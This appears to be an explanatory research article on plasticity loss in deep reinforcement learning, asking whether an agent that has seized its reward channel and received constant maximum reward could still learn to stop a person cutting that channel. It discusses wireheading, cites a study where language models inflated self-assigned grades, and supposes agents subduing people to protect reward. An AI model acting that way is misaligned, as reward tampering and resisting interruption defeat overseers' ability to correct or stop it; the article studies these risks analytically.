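# Plasticity loss after long training on a constant reward

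## What does it mean for a learning agent to lose plasticity?

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to change its predictions quickly in response to new training signals. After long training, a network can lose some of this ability and fit new targets worse or more slowly than a freshly initialized network of the same design. Researchers call this plasticity loss. They have studied it most closely in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward and the training targets keep changing as the agent improves. The best-known findings there concern dormant neurons, which have almost stopped responding, and the primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) count more than 50 methods for preventing or repairing the loss in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

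Researchers have done much less work on agents whose training signal has stopped changing. Suppose that a reinforcement learning agent has gained control of its reward channel, the physical or software path by which reward reaches it. For a very long time, it receives the maximum reward at every step, whatever it does. If someone then tries to cut the channel, could the agent learn to stop them?

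One view is that an agent trained for a long time on a constant reward could not defend its reward channel. Its network has had nothing to learn for so long that, on this view, it has lost the capacity to learn, so when the reward falls, the agent cannot acquire the behaviour that would restore it. Another view is that the agent could defend the channel, either because its network can still learn or because it doesn't need to. The necessary skills may already be in its weights, and it may notice the threat before it loses any reward. Whether an agent that can no longer learn would be safer or only brittle is a separate question.

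### Wireheading and the idle agent

Wireheading is obtaining reward by controlling the reward channel instead of doing the intended task. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves with a lever. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that the rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and lost all interest in food, water and sleep.

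The popular picture of a wireheaded machine is much more placid. Yampolskiy reports, without naming them, that some people believe a system able to understand and change itself would "no longer be driven to do anything useful from our point of view". The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet, reproduced in the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". In the forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, whose author claims no expertise, the machine would "brick" itself and stop responding to commands. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, says wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped acting, but a problem if a powerful AI took steps to keep people from interrupting it.

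Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, is an old example of the idle outcome. Lenat would sometimes leave it running overnight and find it "dead" in the morning. It had come to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and doing nothing produced no errors. But the episode isn't evidence about plasticity, because Eurisko learned by editing explicit rules, or about self-defence, because no one threatened its new source of reward.

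*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a use for this kind of idleness. It suggests giving a model a desire to score well on the task at hand, then promising it the maximum score in deployment whatever it does. The desire should then give the model no reason to prefer one action over another, so its other motives would guide its behaviour. Redwood Research presents the design as untested, and it depends on the model believing the promise. If the reward channel is threatened, the model can no longer count on receiving the maximum score.

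Writers on the other side expect a wireheaded agent to protect its reward. One danger Yampolskiy lists is a system that subdues or kills people because they might interfere with its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the same incentive in a case close to the opening one: an agent that had neutralized every threat to itself could secure maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. In a 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander writes that people with stimulating electrodes defend the button "with desperation and ferocity". He adds that a wireheaded AI might seize computers to store an ever larger reward number. That would require a reward with no ceiling, and the reward in the opening case has one. But even an agent with a capped reward has an incentive to protect the channel, because an interruption would reduce its future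 reward.

Plasticity loss is a decline in an agent's ability to learn, so it could leave even a motivated agent unable to learn how to act. This is a different problem from the one described by the idle view, which holds that a satisfied agent has no reason to act.

### A model that raised its own reward

The first stage of the opening case, in which a trained system pushes its own reward to the maximum, has already happened on a small scale. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries automatically by their overlap with a reference text.

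Each task had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was its reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a response more likely when its reward exceeds a running average of recent rewards.

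On summarization, the self-graded Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both near 0.20, so the self-graded model was also worse at the task. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summarization and about 0.20 on sentiment.

Only part of that inflation came from the incentive. On summarization, inflation was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where grades earned nothing, so control of the reward can explain only the remaining 0.37 or so. On the other two tasks, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or slightly undergraded themselves. Self-grading also did not always lead models to neglect the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

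Africa and Ting point out that the models were fairly small and that writing down a high grade is about the simplest form of wireheading. The larger gap for the present question is that they did not withdraw the reward afterwards or test whether the models could still learn. Training was also short, at 500 rounds, and changed only small added sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, leaving the original network untouched.

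### Why a saturated reward becomes a constant target

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. It then receives a reward. It aims to maximize the discounted sum of future rewards, in which each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. The value function is the agent's estimate of this sum from a given state.

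Call a reward saturated when it stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. If that maximum is 1 and γ is 0.99, the value of any state is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Africa and Ting derive the same expression, 1/(1 − γ), for an agent that wireheads at every step. This sum doesn't depend on the state, so with γ = 0.99 the correct value is 100 in every state.

An agent cannot wait for an endless sum before it learns, so many algorithms use a bootstrapped target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next state. The network then takes a gradient step, a small change to its weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the target. Under a saturated reward, if the network predicts 100 everywhere, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and the error is zero. This is a constant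 target, meaning that it is the same number for every input.

The network needs time to get there. If it starts by predicting zero and fits each set of targets exactly before computing the next, the targets are 1, then 1.99, then about 2.97. They pass 50 after 69 rounds and 99 after 459. The reward therefore has to stay saturated for a long time to produce a long stretch of constant targets.

The figure of 100 depends on two conditions, and the first is that every action gives the same reward. If the agent has to keep choosing a wireheading action, its value estimates still differ slightly between actions. Africa and Ting prove that when honest work gives a reward of at most r, where r is below 1, a single step of it lowers the discounted total by at least 1 − r. With r at 0.2, constant wireheading is worth 100, and one step of work followed by wireheading is worth at most 99.2. The network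 must still represent that small difference, which disappears when the reward is fully saturated.

The other condition is that the channel lasts forever. An agent that expected a 1% chance at each step of losing all future reward would estimate the value at about 50. A network trained only on uninterrupted reward has no data from which to learn that lower value.

### How researchers measure plasticity

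Two networks can make the same predictions but differ in how easily they can learn new ones. Most of the networks in this literature consist of layers of ReLU units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features, and its prediction is a weighted sum of them. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) compares two networks that output zero for every input, one because its final weights are zero and the other because all its ReLU units output zero. The first adapts to new targets far more easily, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back to its incoming weights.

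Researchers therefore measure plasticity by giving the network something new to learn. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define it as

P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)].

Here θₜ are the network's weights at time t, and ℓ is the error on a probe task, a new target drawn at random. θₜ* are the weights after the network has trained on the probe for a fixed number of steps, E is the average over many probes, and b is a baseline error. The suggested baseline is the variance of the probe's targets, which is the error of a predictor that always outputs their mean. Plasticity loss over a training run is the change in P since the start, so the baseline cancels out.

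For example, suppose b is 0.5 and a fresh network reduces the average probe error to 0.05, so its plasticity is 0.45. If the same network reduces the error only to 0.30 after long training, its plasticity is 0.20, a loss of 0.25.

Lyle and colleagues paused the agent every 5,000 steps, copied its weights, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random targets before resuming the original run. They made each target by passing the agent's stored observations through a newly randomized network, multiplying the output by 100,000 and taking the sine. Because the multiplier is so large, even similar observations get unrelated values between −1 and 1, so the network has to memorize a target that is close to random noise.

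They added the agent's own mean prediction to this noise. Value estimates drift away from zero as an agent improves, so probes centred on zero would have favoured fresh networks, whose predictions start there. The adjustment is sensible for their purposes, but it leaves out something important here. An agent that predicts 100 everywhere would face probe targets between 99 and 101. If its reward channel were cut, it would have to learn to tell states apart again and also bring its predictions down from 100, and the test would show only whether it could do the first.

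The fixed training budget also affects whether a network seems able to relearn. When Lyle and colleagues plotted the error during probe training for one of their networks, the error fell more slowly for later checkpoints but did not level off early at a high value. A network that seems unable to relearn may therefore just need more time than it is given, and in the opening case the person at the cable sets that time.

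Klein and colleagues generalize this definition and several others by measuring plasticity loss as the error a network reaches on a new task after its earlier training, minus the error a randomly initialized network reaches on the same task with the same optimizer. A positive difference means the network has lost plasticity.

Probe tasks take a lot of compute, so researchers also use feature rank, an indicator that takes less. Feature rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features of different states differ by more than a small threshold. In their 2022 paper, Lyle and colleagues computed it by sampling n states, writing each state's features as one row of a matrix, dividing the matrix by √n and counting its singular values above the threshold. A singular value measures how far the rows extend along one independent direction. If every state produces identical non-zero features,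 the count is 1, because the rows all lie along a single line. If the features have shrunk to zero, the count is 0. In either case, changing the final layer's weights cannot give two states different values unless earlier layers change first.

Low feature rank is only a warning sign of plasticity loss. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on a range of small tasks and found that higher feature rank went with higher plasticity in some tasks and lower plasticity in others. This is evidence against low rank as a general cause of plasticity loss.

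### Forgetting, capacity and generalization

Plasticity loss, which makes new skills harder to learn, is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task gets worse at the first. The agent in the opening case could have either problem. Its failure to protect equipment from interference would be forgetting if it once had the skill and lost it, or plasticity loss if it cannot learn the skill when the reward falls.

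A network that has lost plasticity is not necessarily too small. Representational capacity is the range of functions that a network could produce under some setting of its weights, and training doesn't change it because the architecture stays the same. Lyle and colleagues note that a network with a billion parameters may be able to represent a rich class of functions and still be untrainable if all its units are saturated. The terminology is confusing because the 2022 paper used "capacity loss" for a declining ability to fit new targets, which most researchers now call plasticity loss.

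Poor generalization after pretraining is more closely related to plasticity loss. A network trained first on a limited set of data may later fit a larger set well but predict unseen examples worse than a network that started fresh. Some researchers count this as lost plasticity, and Klein and colleagues include a "generalization gap" between pretrained and fresh networks in their general definition. The measure built on probe tasks is narrower and tests only whether the network can reduce its error on the inputs it is training on. That is the relevant test for an agent whose reward has just been cut, because the agent has to learn from the states it is in and has no separate test set.

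## What do dormant neurons and the primacy bias show about deep reinforcement learning?

The worry that a long-trained agent could become unable to learn comes from experiments in which agents play video games or control simulated robots for ordinary rewards. These experiments leave little doubt that plasticity loss is real and can be severe. Researchers disagree about its cause, and the cause matters here because a saturated reward removes some of the conditions under which the loss occurred.

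### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the units in an agent's network that had almost stopped responding. For each unit i in a layer of H units, they computed the score

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ( (1/H) · Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| ).

Here hᵢ(x) is the unit's output for input x, and E is the average over a sample of inputs. The score is the unit's average activation divided by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. For example, if a layer has four units with average activations of 2, 1, 0.95 and 0.05, the layer's mean is 1 and the last unit scores 0.05. That unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025.

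Sokar and colleagues set τ to zero in their main analyses, so there they count a unit as dormant only if it outputs zero for every input in the sample. The score is also relative to the other units in the layer, so it would not change if all their outputs shrank by the same proportion.

The experiments mainly used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of it. As DQN agents learned to play Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily. The share also rose in a more data-efficient relative of DQN and in soft actor-critic (SAC), which is used for tasks such as walking and trains a policy network alongside its value networks. Replacing the ReLU units with another type lowered the number of dormant neurons slightly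 but did not stop the rise.

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN agents more on the same experience by raising the replay ratio, which is the number of gradient steps an agent takes for each step in its environment. DQN's default is 0.25, or one gradient step for every four steps of play. When they raised the ratio, in tests up to 2, more neurons became dormant and the agents' scores collapsed. They could not say conclusively that the dormant neurons caused the collapse.

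Once neurons became dormant, they tended to stay dormant. Sokar and colleagues compared the dormant neurons at each point in training with those that had been dormant earlier, and the overlap grew over time. They also deleted neurons as soon as they became dormant, and the agents played just as well. At a threshold of zero, deleting a neuron should have almost no immediate effect, because it was contributing nothing. The agents' later learning did not suffer either, so it had not depended on those neurons becoming active again. But the agents were still playing the same game, and they might have needed the lost neurons to learn a new task.

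Another experiment did involve a new task. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN agent that had trained at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant neurons, then trained its network to copy the outputs of a different agent that played well. They also trained a randomly initialized network on the same task. Over five runs, the fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant neurons as training went on.

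This is direct evidence of plasticity loss, since the old network failed to learn something that a fresh one could. It doesn't show that dormant neurons were responsible, because long training had changed the old network in other ways, such as the size of its weights. But agents scored higher when Sokar and colleagues re-initialized only the dormant neurons, which strengthens the case that dormancy contributes to the loss.

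### The primacy bias

A network that overfits its first experiences can also learn worse from everything that follows. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an extreme case with SAC agents trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run. An ordinary agent took one gradient step per environment step. A "heavily primed" agent collected only 100 data points, took 100,000 gradient steps on them, and then trained as usual. It never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new data points.

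Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train an agent this way in practice. But their primed agent, like the agent in the opening case, trains for a very long time on experience from which it learns little. The comparison is limited because the primed agent's reward was not saturated, and its bootstrapped targets could move as its own estimates changed.

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether a failing agent keeps performing badly because it explores badly and so collects poor data. They trained a SAC agent with nine gradient steps per environment step, which was enough to make it perform badly, and then gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same design. The fresh agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance on the task, so the data were good enough and the old network had been unable to use them.

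That result suggests that after an agent's reward channel fails, an overfitted network might not be able to learn how to restore the reward, even from experience that contains everything it needs.

If the damage is in the weights, replacing them should help. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of each agent's network but kept its replay buffer. They tried this with SAC, with SPR on Atari games, and with DrQ on simulated robots controlled from camera images. The scores below are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results), and each is the best across several training settings.

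| Algorithm | Part of the network reset | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Final layer | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Everything | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last three of seven layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains range from about 26% to 34%, but resets brought no major benefit on one robot task where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently. The agents recovered quickly after each reset because they could relearn from the experience stored in the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer as well, performance suffered badly.

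### Agents that face one task after another

Each of these agents had a single task. An agent that has to respond when its reward channel is cut faces a new task, so experiments in which the task changes are closer to its situation.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single agent on a repeating sequence of Atari games using Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. The agent played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, keeping its weights and replay buffer. Some experiments ran for 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

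With five games in the cycle, the agent usually did well on its first visit to a game. On later visits it learned more slowly and typically finished with a worse policy, until it eventually stopped improving. The same decline appeared with ten games, with shorter and longer visits, and with DQN.

Forgetting alone cannot explain this. Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with an idealized agent that forgets everything whenever the game changes but relearns each game to its first-visit score. Rainbow scored lower than this agent would.

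Measurements inside the network are consistent with this failure. Over successive visits to the game Alien, the agent's error stayed large, which should have produced large gradients. Instead, the gradients shrank, the weights changed less and less, and fewer units were active. Because inactive ReLU units block the gradient, a network with many of them can make large errors and still barely change.

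The size of the change between tasks seemed to matter. When Abbas and colleagues cycled an agent through modes of a single game, which change the rules but keep much of the game the same, they found clear plasticity loss in only one of three games. In Breakout, performance fell over successive visits, most sharply in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in every mode except one. With just five runs per experiment in the main test, Abbas and colleagues claim only that such failures can happen.

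In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran much longer sequences of tasks. They paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network to tell one pair apart, then another, and so on. The tasks did not get harder over time, so any decline had to come from the network. On early tasks, the best networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

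Dohare and colleagues reset the final layer's weights to zero at the start of each task. The decline must therefore have come from the earlier layers, which no longer supplied features that a new final layer could learn well from.

In a separate experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to classify images from a set of categories that began with five and grew by five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, and it beat networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories the earlier training began to hurt, and by 100 the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of networks trained from scratch.

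They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates its policy from the agent's most recent experience. When they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More surprisingly, when they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its feature rank had fallen sharply, and its weights kept growing.

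The ant with constant friction is the best evidence here that an agent can ruin its own network without any change in the outside world. But the ant's reward still depended on how it moved, so changes in its policy also changed its experience and the rewards its network had to predict. The result may therefore not apply to an agent that wireheads for a long time on a constant reward, even though that agent's world also stays the same.

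Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked more systematically at on-policy agents, which train only on experience from their current policy. Their PPO agents moved through small mazes, collecting blue jewels worth +1 and avoiding red ones worth −1. Training proceeded in rounds of 100 mazes, and between rounds the researchers changed the mazes in one of three ways:

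- **Permute:** they shuffled the pixels of the agent's view.
- **Window:** they replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
- **Expand:** they added 100 new mazes to the existing ones.

In the permute and window conditions, agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with fresh weights. In the expand condition, earlier training helped on the training mazes but hurt performance on unseen ones.

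The window result is striking because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones, with the same rules, rewards and general look. Only the positions of the walls and jewels differed. Abbas and colleagues had found little or no plasticity loss in two of their three games when the task changed only modestly. Evidently, an agent can become less able to learn even when its tasks are similar.

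### No single symptom explains the loss

By 2023, researchers had several candidate causes that often accompanied plasticity loss: dormant or dead units, large weights, and features or weight matrices of low rank. Lyle and colleagues tested whether any of them could be the cause, using the 128 DQN agents whose feature ranks had given mixed results. They reasoned that a real cause should be related to plasticity in the same direction across tasks and kinds of input.

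None of the candidate explanations had a consistent relationship with plasticity loss. Larger weights correlated with greater plasticity loss in agents trained on small colour photographs, but this correlation was slightly reversed in agents trained on handwritten digits. The correlation between plasticity loss and the rank of the weight matrices also changed direction with the type of image, and the correlation with the number of inactive units changed direction with how the task gave rewards. Most of the correlations were weak.

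This rules out a simple universal explanation, such as "networks lose plasticity when their units die". Dead units can still do harm, because a layer in which every unit is dead blocks the gradient. But a network can lose plasticity in several ways, and the main one may differ between tasks.

Juliani and Ash found a clearer pattern in their maze experiments, where agents with larger weights and more dead units had lost more performance. When they combined several measures in one statistical model, the number of dead units no longer helped predict performance on the training mazes, which suggests that the size of the weights accounted for its predictive power. On unseen mazes, the number of dead units was the only measure that still helped predict performance. They suggest that plasticity loss may depend on how far a network's weights have moved from their initial values.

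An earlier experiment by Lyle and colleagues complicates that idea by showing that the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. They started two copies of the same network and moved their weights by steps of equal size. One copy followed the gradient on a changing task, and the other moved in random directions. Both became harder to train, but the copy that followed the gradient deteriorated faster. Only in that copy did reducing the error on some inputs come to increase the error on others.

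Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain mathematically why a network with high-rank features can still be unable to learn. They constructed a small ReLU network with such features but with final weights that are all zero. Its new task is to output 1 for one input, −1 for another, and 0 for the rest. The network gives the first two inputs identical features, so their gradients for the final layer cancel exactly. No gradient reaches the earlier layer either, because the final weights are zero, so the network never learns the task however long it trains.

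With 100 possible inputs, this network's features would have an effective rank of 98, close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with random weights in its earlier layer would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one step. Such an exact cancellation is unlikely to arise on its own, and they designed the example only to isolate the problem. A network whose features have a high rank can tell many inputs apart but may still be unable to distinguish the ones that matter for its next task.

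They also tested how well common measures predict learning. They trained small networks on long sequences of tasks, saved them at intervals, and measured how much each saved network improved on a new task. A useful measure should identify which of two saved networks would learn more, and guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure ranked correctly for improvement after one gradient step.

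| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Handwritten digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active neurons | 0.671 | 0.346 |
| Effective rank of the features | 0.698 | 0.858 |
| Rank of the Hessian (curvature) | 0.734 | 0.821 |
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.906 |

On the digits, networks with more active neurons tended to learn less, so the share of active neurons predicted learning worse than guessing. This is strong evidence against using the number of dormant neurons as a general test of plasticity. But the evidence comes only from supervised learning and small networks, and Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work.

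Optimization readiness, their own measure, combines the strength of the gradient on the new task, relative to the current error, with the consistency of that gradient across small samples of data. They prove that under standard assumptions a high value guarantees some improvement in the next step. The measure uses the new task itself, which makes its success less surprising. Using it to predict whether a wireheaded agent could learn to defend its reward channel would require training examples of the threat before the threat arrived.

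Their networks' ability to improve on new tasks also rose quickly at first and then gradually declined. The image classifier trained by Dohare and colleagues similarly benefited from its earlier training at first. An agent's training time alone is therefore a poor guide to its plasticity.

### Spectral collapse

A newer explanation of plasticity loss is based on the curvature of a network's error as a function of its weights. The Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, so an eigenvalue near zero means that the error has almost no curvature in that direction.

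Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that networks fail on new tasks after most of these eigenvalues have shrunk towards zero. They call this spectral collapse. Their explanation uses a simplified network in which the error splits into independent components. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the same factor at every gradient step, so the fraction left after K steps is

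(1 − ηλ)ᴷ.

With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink an error component with an eigenvalue of 1 to about 0.004% of its original size, but leave about 90% of a component with an eigenvalue of 0.01. The second component would need about 100,000 steps to shrink as much as the first. If most of the error on a new task lies in such slow directions, the network cannot learn the task in the time available, though it could with enough steps.

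This fits the earlier finding by Lyle and colleagues that older networks learned probe tasks more slowly without levelling off at a high error. Raising the learning rate doesn't easily fix the slowness, because too large a step in the steepest directions makes the error grow. A network whose loss landscape is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest is therefore slow to train.

Prakash and colleagues found the predicted pattern in full networks. On the sequence of ImageNet tasks, networks with more non-negligible eigenvalues at the start of a task reached higher accuracy on it. In ordinary training, the eigenvalues were spread widely at task 100 and had collapsed by task 1,400. They report that existing remedies designed for different symptoms all prevented the collapse. From this they conclude that inactive neurons, large weights and overfitting are different aspects of one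 phenomenon.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The link between eigenvalues and accuracy is a correlation, and a remedy that prevents spectral collapse may also change other things that matter. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a different measure of Hessian rank predicted learning better than chance but clearly less well than optimization readiness. The theory is also incomplete for value learning, which often uses a squared error. With that loss, the eigenvalues that control learning in the simplified network do not change during training, so the model can explain what happens after a collapse but not how training would cause one.

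Experiments by Prakash and colleagues also weaken the older idea that low feature rank is the main problem. Networks trained with a penalty that kept feature rank high and did nothing else still lost plasticity in all four test environments, including the ant with changing friction.

### Overfitting or runaway value estimates?

The primacy bias has held up as an observation, but researchers now dispute its cause. Nikishin and colleagues attributed it to overfitting. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites later work by Hussing and colleagues, who attribute it to runaway value estimates instead. If the estimate inside a bootstrapped target is too high, the target is too high too, and training on it can push the estimates higher still.

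Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for both problems in SAC agents that controlled three simulated robots. They added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they trained the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, to change each of its predictions by a random amount between −1 and 1. The score is the fraction of the initial error that this training removes in a fixed number of steps.

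When the task was to make a four-legged robot run, most of the agents that did no better than random behaviour had lost plasticity catastrophically, and noisier observations made such a loss more common. On the easiest task, agents with noisy observations instead kept more plasticity on average, possibly because the noise stopped them from settling early on a simple behaviour. Noise also makes the task itself harder, so these correlations can't show how much of the failure was due to lost plasticity.

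Bordne and Biedenkapp found that networks lost the most plasticity early in training. When they reset the networks at regular intervals, plasticity dropped again after each reset, but by less each time. Each new network trained for the same period, so training time alone can't explain the smaller drops. The training data must have mattered too, since later networks learned from a larger store of experience, including more from better policies.

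In the hardest noisy setting on the four-legged robot, the ordinary SAC agent's value estimates grew out of control and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable value estimates were the main failure there, while overfitting and gradual plasticity loss usually caused milder declines. They saw no comparable growth on the humanoid walking task, where agents also often failed. Their evidence, which covers only three tasks and one algorithm, supports treating runaway value estimates as one of several causes of failure.

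The broadest of the older claims, that deep reinforcement learning can leave a network less able to learn than a fresh one, therefore has the best support. Researchers have seen this with several algorithms and many kinds of task. Resets have also repeatedly helped SAC agents. Several groups have found that dormant neurons accumulate, but the number of dormant neurons doesn't reliably indicate how well a network will learn. The evidence on shrinking gradients is mixed. Abbas and colleagues found them in Rainbow. Juliani and Ash found no significant correlation between gradient size and performance in PPO, but gradient size did help to predict performance when they combined it with other measures.

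### The targets kept changing

All these agents and networks had to keep revising what they had learned. In some experiments the researchers forced the revisions by switching games, relabelling images or altering the friction under a robot's feet. In others the agent's own progress made revision necessary, because a better policy leads to different experience and higher value estimates.

Sokar and colleagues tested which kind of change contributes most to dormant neurons. When they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play, so that the agents' inputs no longer depended on their behaviour, dormant neurons still accumulated. They then trained a network to classify images while repeatedly shuffling the labels. The number of dormant neurons jumped at each shuffle, but fell when the labels were fixed. They concluded that changing targets are the main source of dormant neurons. This agrees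 with Lyle and colleagues' observation that plasticity loss occurs most reliably when a network has to overwrite its earlier predictions.

Under a fully saturated reward, the targets eventually settle at a single constant value, so the network no longer has to keep fitting new ones. The ant that forgot how to walk and the heavily primed robot are only partly similar to this case. Their environments stayed the same, but their rewards still varied and their value estimates could still change.

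The experiments on changing rewards therefore don't show that a long period of constant reward would destroy an agent's plasticity. But an agent that learned to control its reward channel did so while its reward was still changing, and its network could have lost much of its plasticity before the reward reached its maximum.

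## What does a network learn when every target is the same number?

To fit a constant target, a network must bring its predictions to the right level and remove any differences between them. The target gives it no reason to tell states apart. Mathematical analysis shows that one idealized network loses the features it once used to do so, while another keeps them. Which one a real agent resembles depends mostly on how many outputs it has and whether they are trained along with the rest of the network.

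### How errors move the features

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study a simplified value network. Each state x has its own list of K features, φ(x), which training can change directly, without going through earlier layers. An output head, which is a list of K weights w, turns those features into the value estimate φ(x)·w. The error in a state is

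δ(x) = r(x) + γ · (average estimate for the next state) − φ(x)·w,

where r(x) is the reward. Training changes the features and the head at the rates

dφ(x)/dt = α δ(x) w and dw/dt = β Σₓ δ(x) φ(x).

Here α and β are learning rates, and t is continuous time, which approximates many small gradient steps. Under the first equation, an error moves a state's features only along the direction of the head's weights.

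Now suppose that the network has M heads, all predicting the same value from the same features. Lyle and Rowland draw each head's weights at random with mean zero and variance 1/M, and then hold them fixed. As M grows, the heads together cover every direction in feature space equally, and the features follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Rεᵀ.

Φ is the matrix of features, with one row per state, and R is the column of rewards. P is the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state (it is unrelated to the plasticity measure P defined earlier). I is the identity matrix, and ε is the sum of all the heads' weights, a random vector with K entries. The solution is

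Φₜ = exp(−t(I − γP)) (Φ₀ − Φ∞) + Φ∞, with Φ∞ = (I − γP)⁻¹Rεᵀ.

The features start at Φ₀ and converge to Φ∞. Since (I − γP)⁻¹R is the column of true values, each state's features end up equal to its true value times ε.

If the reward is zero everywhere, Φ∞ is also zero. Lyle and colleagues (2022) state as a corollary that every feature of every state then tends to zero, and so does the feature rank. They suggest this may be one reason why agents in games with rare rewards lose feature rank. Lyle and Rowland show that as the features shrink, they increasingly line up with patterns in the environment's transitions, so the information in them shrinks in magnitude before it is lost.

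### A constant reward makes every state look alike

The case of a constant, non-zero reward follows in two lines. It is a derivation from the theorem, not a published result. Each row of P sums to 1, so averaging a constant over the possible next states gives the same constant back. If the reward is r in every state, the true value is therefore r/(1 − γ) in every state, and

Φ∞ = r/(1 − γ) · 1εᵀ,

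where 1 is a column of ones. Every row of this matrix is the same. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, every state has the features 100ε. The feature rank is 1, and no choice of final weights can give two states different values.

In this model the final features have rank 1 under any non-zero reward, because every row is a multiple of ε. When rewards vary, the multiples vary too. A state worth 80 has features 80ε and a state worth 20 has features 20ε, so a head can still separate them by value. A constant reward removes this last difference, but the rank is still 1, so measuring feature rank would not reveal the loss.

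Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), shows that features collapse under zero reward even when there are only as many heads as features, rather than infinitely many, provided that the heads point in perpendicular directions. The same holds for a constant reward. For example, suppose a network has two features and two fixed heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each head outputs one feature. If both heads must output 100 in every state, the features must be (100, 100) in every state.

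This small network is also a better model of a trained agent than the infinite one, because its heads make correct predictions. With infinitely many heads, each head's weights are so small that its estimate stays near zero, and the features stop moving only because the heads' errors push them in directions that cancel out.

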